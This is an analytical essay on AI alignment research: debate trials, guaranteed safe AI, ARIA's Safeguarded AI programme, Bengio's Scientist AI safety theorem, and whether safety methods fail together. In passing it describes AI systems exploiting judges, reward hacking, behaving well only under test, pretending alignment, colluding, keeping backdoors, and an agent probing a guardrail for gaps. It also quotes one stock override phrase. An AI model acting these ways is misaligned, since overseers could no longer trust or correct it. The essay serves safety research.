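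The newest large trial tests this harder case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person judged one dispute about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. They also used several AI models as judges.

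| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after debates, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

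The gains for people were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the total of 507. For a single debate, the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people at first and 53 at the end. That group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, and about ten points below the group with one adviser, so an unlucky start may explain some of its improvement. The final gap of about nine points between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

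A final score of 57.6% is also low for a method meant to supervise systems more capable than people. Irving and colleagues had suggested having several judges vote, and voting produced the best human result. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right three times out of four, but they were only 28% of the total.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not. Models instructed to start from a false belief rarely recovered through debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the most, going from 4% to 20%. These results matter because human time is expensive, and most plans for using debate at scale would have an AI model judge nearly all the debates.

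Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side and didn't train it, so their trial measures how well judges handle debates, not whether training on debates makes AI systems honest, which is the aim of the proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) provided the first evidence on something closer to that aim. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Training with debate reduced it compared with ordinary training in which another AI model gives the ratings. The method hasn't yet been extended to tasks whose answers no computer can check, where people would most need it. In another 2026 experiment, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

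People seem to benefit from debate in some conditions, but nobody has yet shown that the honest debater wins when highly capable debaters are trained intensively to persuade a human judge.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want assurance that doesn't depend on a judge noticing every problem. They don't think testing can provide it. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might even recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Their alternative has three parts:

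- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other people's behaviour. The specification would include traffic rules and limits on collision risk. While the car is driving, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system would take over if they didn't.

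A successful proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those that no tester thought of. Nobody would need to understand the AI system, because the verifier could check its outputs instead. People also wouldn't have to trust whatever found the proof, since a few hundred lines of code can check one.

Writing the specification is easy for some machines and extremely hard for others. An engineer can list the pathogens that a DNA synthesiser must never make. But "never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical definition, and whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person. An engineer could instead forbid something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that optimises hard may find actions that obey the rule and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and reply that most approaches to AI safety need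 some formal statement of what the system should do.

### A proof about the wrong world

If a world model is wrong, a proof about it doesn't establish anything about the real world. This has already happened on a small scale, when attackers broke into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were valid, but they relied on false assumptions about how the machine behaved.

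Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The formula is correct, but somebody has to supply ε, and a model can be most wrong where nobody has checked it, as Livermore's fusion simulations were. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

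Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model at all, but the system's predictions might depend on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and their proposal works best with a model that experts can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and clarity when the model has to include people. They suggest specifying a wide range of possible human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This is safer, but widening the range reduces the number of useful actions that anyone can prove safe.

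Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and probably their strongest point, because other people can criticise an assumption once it is written down. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and a formal proof may give people more confidence than the model behind it justifies.

One way to get the world model is to have an AI system learn many competing theories from data. Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, has developed this approach into a proposal called Scientist AI.

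### When proofs became cheap

In 2024 there was also the practical objection that proving even fairly simple properties of a program took specialists a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues correctly expected AI to take over much of this work.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started formalising a proof in 2024 and expected it to take years. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), he congratulated Anthropic on finishing first and explained that Claude had followed a 1995 account of the original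 proof, while he was formalising a more modern one.

Claude was translating an argument that people had already found. AI systems can also find new proofs, as OpenAI's did for the Unique Games Conjecture, so the labour that proofs require is now a much weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI than it was in 2024. But a statement can be proved only if it is true, and nobody knows whether today's large neural networks have the properties a safety engineer would want.

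A property may be true but have no manageable proof. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme published in May 2026, gives the example of a neural network that must keep a power grid stable. It proposes searching for a *certificate* instead. One kind of certificate is a quantity, like energy, that is positive whenever the grid is away from its stable state and falls at every step. If such a quantity exists, the grid has to settle. Finding one can be very hard, but AI systems can do the search, and checking a candidate is much easier.

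As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right statement to prove also matters more. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Anthropic ran a program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's standard library, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported. Engineers can make that comparison because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Engineers have no standard definition of a harmless AI system to compare a specification with.

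### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into turning these ideas into working tools. Dalrymple designed the programme, Safeguarded AI, and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a specification before releasing it.

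ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand of work on specialised AI systems, and it later moved that strand's £18 million to developing verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary commercial progress would probably soon supply the abilities he had meant to pay for.

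ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. These changes came about because of what other people were building and releasing, and no theorem had failed. Ballistic missiles had similarly undercut the case for the nuclear aeroplane.

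The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including the code on millions of Android devices. This is a sensible place to start because a program running on a known chip is far easier to model than a society, and "no outsider can read this memory" is far easier to specify than "no harm". As a precedent, verified components built for an American military research programme withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

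Some of the eight projects aim to contain AI agents. A verified container could be useful even if nobody defines harm, because it only has to keep an agent's actions within permitted channels. It would not protect against harmful advice that the agent sends through those channels.

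## Scientist AI: a safety argument written before the system exists

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to try to build a system he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had outlined the system that February. In July 2026 LawZero announced *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives a formal safety argument for the system's main component. The system doesn't exist yet, so this is an in-principle feasibility argument, and nobody knows whether it will hold in practice.

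Bengio and colleagues want to avoid *implicit agency*, their term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They think current training encourages it in two ways. Developers first train language models to imitate human text, and people write with goals such as persuading others or protecting themselves. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which can teach them to flatter or deceive. Scientist AI would replace both steps. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

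### From raw text to a released answer

The first step, called contextualization, is to rewrite the training text. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim. Contextualization would turn each page into a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date, and that record would be true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

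The Predictor still has to learn which claims are true. For every record that someone claimed X, training adds "X is true" as a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor must estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the records better than habits of speech do, because a single fact can explain why thousands of independent sources agree. A popular myth would be a hard test of this expectation, since thousands of sources repeat it too.

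Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no completed algorithm. This is a serious gap, because the algorithm would have to determine what counts as a fact. It could record a table of medical trial results as measurements or as a claim by the people who ran the trial. If the trial was fraudulent and the algorithm recorded its results as measurements, the Predictor would treat false data as certain.

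The Predictor then learns from the rewritten data, *D*. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, which starts from a prior probability for every possible theory *W* of how the world works, with higher probabilities for simpler theories, and updates them all:

*P*(*W* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *W*) *P*(*W*) / *P*(*D*)

A theory becomes more probable if it made the data likely. The posterior's answer to a question is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by their probabilities. No computer could calculate this exactly, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong.

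A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help with a question. Suppose the question is whether a news report is true, and the Explainer suggests considering whether its source is careful. If the Predictor gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, and thinks the report is 90% likely to be true if so and 50% if not, the report's overall probability should be

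0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

Training penalises the Predictor if its direct answer differs from 78%.

Finally, ordinary code called the Scaffold runs a check, the guardrail, to decide whether to release the answer. It gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a designated harm with and without the answer being released. It converts both to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 0.1%, answering would raise the log-odds by about 6.1, and the Scaffold would presumably withhold the answer. The Scaffold also handles any searches, tools or actions,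 so that people can read the rules governing them.

### Consequence invariance

The central requirement on training is consequence invariance, which means training must never favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. Ordinary reward-based training can easily break this rule, even when it rewards only accuracy.

Suppose depositors read an AI system's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 40%, some of them withdraw their money, and the bank fails 40% of the time. If the forecast is 99%, they all rush to withdraw it, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. Once the outcome is known, the developers give the system a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to that outcome. The average penalty is about 0.67 for the 40% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, so training favours the 99% forecast, which makes the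 bank much more likely to fail.

Under consequence-invariant training, the developers fix the dataset beforehand, and nothing that happens to the bank afterwards affects the score. The Predictor can still learn to answer the hypothetical question of how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 99%. A forecast *q* is consistent if it remains correct once people have reacted to it:

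*q* = *Q*(failure | the system announces *q*)

Here *Q* is the Predictor's answer. Both 40% and 99% satisfy this equation, and the Scaffold would choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

The rule also forbids developers from choosing among trained Predictors based on outcomes after release, which a company with paying customers might find hard to obey.

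The formal definition uses symmetries, which are ways σ of swapping possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) for every such σ, where *y* is the statement in question and *x* is its context. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

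Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number *z* that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the released forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Swapping up and down changes nothing in the prior, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

*Q*(up, at *z*) = 1 − *Q*(up, at −*z*)

To steer the number towards 10 from every starting point, a Predictor would have to forecast more than 50% at both 5 and −5, which the equation rules out. But the equation allows steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they haven't analysed. The protection may be weak for the harms people worry about most, since a future in which people lose control of AI is hardly a mirror image of one in which they keep it.

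They also require only the training process to be invariant, because a randomly initialised network would almost certainly fail the test for Predictors. They admit that even this requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### The safety bound

The safety argument concerns harms that would require many wrong answers that fit together, each hiding part of the danger from the guardrail. A randomly initialised network is very unlikely to make that pattern of errors, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward such errors. Training should therefore rarely produce a dangerous Predictor.

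The theorem makes this precise in four steps:

1. The designers choose a harmful event. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything.
2. The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss.
3. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised.
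4. Let *C* be the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. The bound depends on *C* and *R*, which nobody can calculate directly. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is also a billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

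Bengio and colleagues illustrate why *R* might be tiny with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, it could be far larger. Suppose one Predictor in a million underestimates the harm of flattery in general, and this causes all 10,000 errors. Then at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous, however many errors the harm requires. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so we should expect errors with a common cause. The nuclear aeroplane had a similar problem, because adding routes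 could not reduce the risk from a premise they all shared.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with a geometric argument. It bounds the dangerous fraction in a band by

exp(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + ln *N* − *d*Ψ)

*K*₁ and *K*₂ measure how much training and initialisation favour dangerous Predictors, *N* is the number of harmful error patterns, and *d* is roughly the number of separate directions in which Predictors in the band can differ. Ψ measures how strongly the band's geometry makes harmful patterns rare. In the simplest case, the band is a sphere that initialisation covers evenly. If *d* is a million and 10,000 of those directions matter for the harm, then on average 1% of a Predictor's squared error lies in those 10,000 directions. In this case, the fraction of Predictors with at least 2% of their squared error there is below about 10^−850.

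Real bands are probably not evenly covered spheres. Bengio and colleagues warn that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. A single blind spot on rarely asked questions could be such an error, so the geometric argument doesn't remove the problem.

### What the argument takes for granted

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Contextualization reliably separates facts from claims | Requirements, but no completed algorithm |
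| Only the exact posterior has zero training loss | A requirement for the designers to meet |
| Training is consequence-invariant | A requirement that is hard to check |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | Informal and geometric arguments |
| Training makes them only slightly more common | Informal arguments |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Designers must check or assume this for each use |
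| The prior is neutral and nobody has rigged the data | Assumed |

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't depend on dangerous Predictors being rare. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. This result doesn't show how much computing power is enough, and like the argument from rarity, it requires the posterior to be safe.

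That shared premise is a weak point, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would happen. Suppose a new chemical process is very dangerous, but nothing in the data suggests it. The posterior gives a low probability of harm, the Predictor copies it correctly, and the guardrail releases the instructions. That Predictor may still count as safe by the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

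Some critics call this circular. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes this objection to an earlier theorem by Bengio and others, which applies only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. Checking this condition, according to the note, amounts to checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the theorem was supposed to establish. An online forum automatically rejected the note under its rule against AI-written work, but the objection still deserves an answer.

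The 2026 paper similarly assumes that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct. Bengio and colleagues reply that the models can use language, mathematics and code of any length, so they could express every known scientific theory. This makes the assumption fairly mild, but including the right theory doesn't help if the data can't distinguish it from its rivals. Calling the argument circular is too strong for narrow uses, since engineers can check a model of a computer chip without first solving AI safety, but the objection seems largely right for a system that answers questions about anything.

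Small risks can also add up. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.001, well below the guardrail's threshold. If these increases add, 10,000 answers would raise the log-odds by 10, taking a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

The argument also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, queries designed to fool the system, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, mentions some of these limits but also claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is too strong because, although accuracy and honesty may well support each other inside the Predictor,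 a cautious guardrail will sometimes withhold accurate and useful answers.

### Proposed tests and results so far

Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to prove their assumptions wrong. In the main test, researchers would train many Predictors independently from different random initialisations, sort them into narrow loss bands, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the search could miss some, so finding none would not confirm the claim.

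This test would be difficult in the bands that matter most, where finished Predictors belong. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers could initialise networks for years without getting one in those bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are, but these too would provide evidence rather than a guarantee.

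A second test is whether anything available to the training process, such as the gradients that guide it, can predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If so, training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident, and *C* could be large. Researchers could also check whether the Predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone claimed X", and whether its answers stay the same after translation or paraphrase. They could run these language tests much sooner, on small models.

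As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from any of these tests. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with experiments on each component at increasing scales.

The closest published evidence is an outside researcher's study of existing language models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models questions like the one about the careful news source, with each part of the calculation in a separate conversation. He compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own estimates of the parts. The two answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and they persisted when he reworded the questions.

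When a model's two answers differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, its direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. This supports penalising inconsistency during training. But the two most consistent models were not trained the way Scientist AI would be, and Potash did not test for hidden goals. A system could also give perfectly consistent probabilities that are all wrong.

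### Goals that nobody rewarded

Critics doubt that removing rewards for consequences is enough to prevent hidden goals. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by trapping an existing agent in a box. The reply is that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions by their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* argues that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could work like persistent goals.

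Bengio and colleagues answer that modelling an agent is different from being one. A Predictor that distorts its answers to steer events moves away from the posterior, which the training loss penalises. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all predictors, so training is unlikely to find one by accident.

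The answer about the loss is convincing for a Predictor that has reached the exact posterior, but real training stops earlier. Suppose 1% of the training questions concern safety, and a Predictor distorts its answers to one in ten thousand of those. That is one distorted answer in a million overall, which may barely increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore need the claim that such Predictors are rare, but their share of *all* predictors is a poor guide to how often training would produce them. Accurate language models are also an exponentially small share of all neural networks, yet training reliably produces them. If the ability to plan makes a network better at prediction, training could favour planning without ever rewarding its consequences. Whether that ability would then turn into goals is an open question. The theorem doesn't settle it, because the answer would affect the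 size of *C*, which is unknown.

The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to sustain a deception. But copies with identical weights could follow the same strategy without communicating.

A related problem is that a network might represent something internally without reporting it. Researchers call getting the network to report it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by making the Predictor give probabilities for intermediate statements that people can read. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that this works only for knowledge the system can put into words.

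### Guarding and building agents

LawZero intends to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, names Claude and Gemini as examples. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

The theorem offers less protection in this use than it appears to, because it relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors by the Predictor, and a capable agent could do the coordinating itself. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one dangerous plan in a million, at random. An agent that tries ten million variations would find about ten that pass. The guardrail would fail even though the Predictor had no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument. They do think contextualization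 would help against some attacks, because the system would record an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote.

Bengio also wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the system could estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then act on those estimates. He thinks a modified version of the same mathematics can guarantee such an agent's safety. The 2026 paper doesn't attempt to provide that guarantee. An agent that picks the best-looking of many actions tends to pick ones whose risks the Predictor has underestimated, so an argument for the agent's safety would also have to address uncoordinated errors.

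### Cost, and what the paper supports

Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI need not cost more than current systems, because it can reuse most of their data and techniques, and that it might even be more capable. Wiblin was sceptical, because leading companies would presumably invest more in the idea if that were likely. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

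At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. It might also cost more to run, because the Predictor sometimes has to evaluate many intermediate statements to answer one question. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter.

Starting from an existing language model would save a lot of money, and Bengio and colleagues think experiments with this approach could provide useful evidence. But their safety argument assumes that training starts from a randomly initialised network, which is very unlikely to have coherent goals, whereas a language model that has already learned from human text and rewards might have some. Using an existing model would therefore remove one of the main reasons for thinking that dangerous Predictors are rare.

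The paper conditionally supports a class claim, that some Predictor of this kind could be both accurate and free of dangerous hidden goals. It doesn't establish a design claim, because it specifies requirements for contextualization and training without giving a complete method for either. It offers little evidence for the use claim, that such a system would make other AI systems safe enough without imposing too great a burden.

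LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The demonstrations could show whether contextualization works and whether the guardrail catches harmful actions without blocking too many useful ones. They could provide much less evidence about hidden goals, because a Predictor with such goals might behave well in any demonstration.

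## Where alignment differs from the historical cases

The Wrights' first flight proved in 12 seconds that an aeroplane could carry a pilot. LawZero can't prove as much about Scientist AI with a demonstration, because a safe system has to keep behaving well in situations the demonstration didn't cover. Alignment also differs from flight, tanks and fusion in how much people can learn from failures, in what a test can reveal, and in what happens if a good design loses to a cheaper one.

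### One route to success, many ways to fail

An inventor needs only one route to work, so every new idea raises the chance of success. A safety engineer has to count the ways of failing instead. If there are *m* serious ways, and each has an independent chance *f* of getting past the safeguards, the chance of avoiding them all is

P(safe) = (1 − *f*)^*m*

With 20 independent ways of failing and a 2% chance of each, the chance of avoiding them all is 67%. With 50, it is 36%. Branwen's advice to look for more routes doesn't directly apply to alignment, because each new way to fail that someone identifies is a real reason to lower the estimate of success.

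But developers can use several safety methods at once, and a failure then gets through only if every method misses it. If there are *r* methods, and each independently misses any given failure with probability *q*, the chance becomes

P(safe) = (1 − *q*^*r*)^*m*

The formula for a project with several steps also applies here, with ways of failing in place of steps and safety methods in place of routes. If there are 20 ways of failing and each method has a 10% chance of missing any given one, one method gives a 12% chance of safety, two give 82% and three give 98%. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that alignment could succeed in any of several ways, just as it could fail in several. Finding a flaw in one method doesn't show that the others share it.

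### Do safety methods fail together?

The 98% depends on the methods failing independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this matters. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent methods.

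Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Besides debate and Scientist AI, the methods were:

- training on people's ratings of a system's answers
- training on ratings from another AI system that follows written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system
- representation engineering, which finds the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them
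- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants, and training then teaches a system to do what the whole team did

They ran no experiments. For each pair, they reasoned from published work about whether the condition could make the method fail.

| Condition | Methods it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
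| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, amplification | |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate, amplification | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
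| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

(Dung and Mai are inconsistent about amplification. Their discussion treats it as open to pretence and collusion, as here, but their own summary table does not.)

Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training require few extra resources and share nearly all their weaknesses, because developers apply all three to the same kind of pretrained model. A company that already trains on human ratings would gain little protection by adding the other two. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses. Apart from the open question of how many resources debate requires, only the last condition could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two,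 though nobody knows whether debate training would work inside the standard training process.

A 2024 experiment supports the worry that safety methods share weaknesses. Researchers trained a language model to misbehave whenever its input contained a certain trigger, and three standard safety methods together could not reliably remove the behaviour.

The table is a useful list of questions but weak evidence about the answers. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and a simple yes or no can't show how often two methods would fail together. Some of the best marks also depend on disputed assumptions. Debate gets credit for exposing deception because of theorems about ideal debaters, and Scientist AI gets credit because it is supposed to be non-agentic, though critics doubt that it would be. Methods that exist only on paper tend to look good in such comparisons, as Rickover complained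 about reactors.

The argument about overlap is sound even if many entries are wrong, and it implies that a less reliable method can be the better addition if its failures overlap less with those of the existing method. Suppose a developer's present method fails 10% of the time. Adding a second method that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

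### The first critical try

Aircraft became safe largely because people learned from crashes. *History of System Safety* (Braman, 2018) describes the approach as designing an aircraft with the best knowledge available, flying it until it crashed, then fixing it and flying again. Tank designers also learned from battle, although the enemy learned too. *100 things that make safer skies* (Flight Safety Australia) explains that the nuclear and oil industries can't work this way because a single accident can be catastrophic. They have to look for hazards in advance.

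Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that superintelligent AI is the extreme case:

1. At some point, an AI system will be able to kill everyone or take control permanently if it tries.
2. Until then, researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to do this.
3. Their safety methods must therefore work in conditions that differ from every test. The new system will have options that no earlier one had, and some problems may first appear at that level.
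4. If the methods fail, nobody gets to try again.

He calls this the first critical try. He doesn't claim that weaker systems teach nothing, only that they may not teach enough.

In 2026 he restated the argument with examples from engineering and war. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and could not send a correction. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer, launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, propellant leaked past valves during its eleven months in space and reacted when the craft prepared to fire its engine. NASA had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test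 on the ground had reproduced those eleven months.

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the French border forts of the 1930s. French generals had learned from the First World War and expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for them to respond. The attack came faster than they expected, and France fell before it could learn from the mistake. This is the weakest of the three cases. Readers of his essay pointed out that the forts were meant to divert the attack north, where the French army would meet it, and that Germany also had only one try and succeeded.

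Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offers the Moon landing as a counterexample in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. People got it right the first time by practising in situations that were less dangerous but similar enough. Both writers chose their cases to make a point, so neither list shows how often first attempts succeed. RAND studied a less selective sample of industrial plants, where the number of unproven steps best predicted how far a first plant would fall short. By that standard, how much is new about the first dangerous AI system matters most.

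### How much carries over

Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try but thinks researchers can learn a great deal before it. They can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in systems that are still bad at it. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so that safety methods never have to handle one huge jump in ability. Sam Marks, then a mathematics student moving into alignment research, made similar points in reply to Christiano. He thought AI systems might start to deceive people before they could do it competently, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

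Carlsmith distinguishes whether a failure would be final from how likely it is, two questions that people often conflate. A failure that would be final is frightening only if it is also fairly likely. He thinks the real worry is that nothing safe enough to test will be similar enough to the dangerous case.

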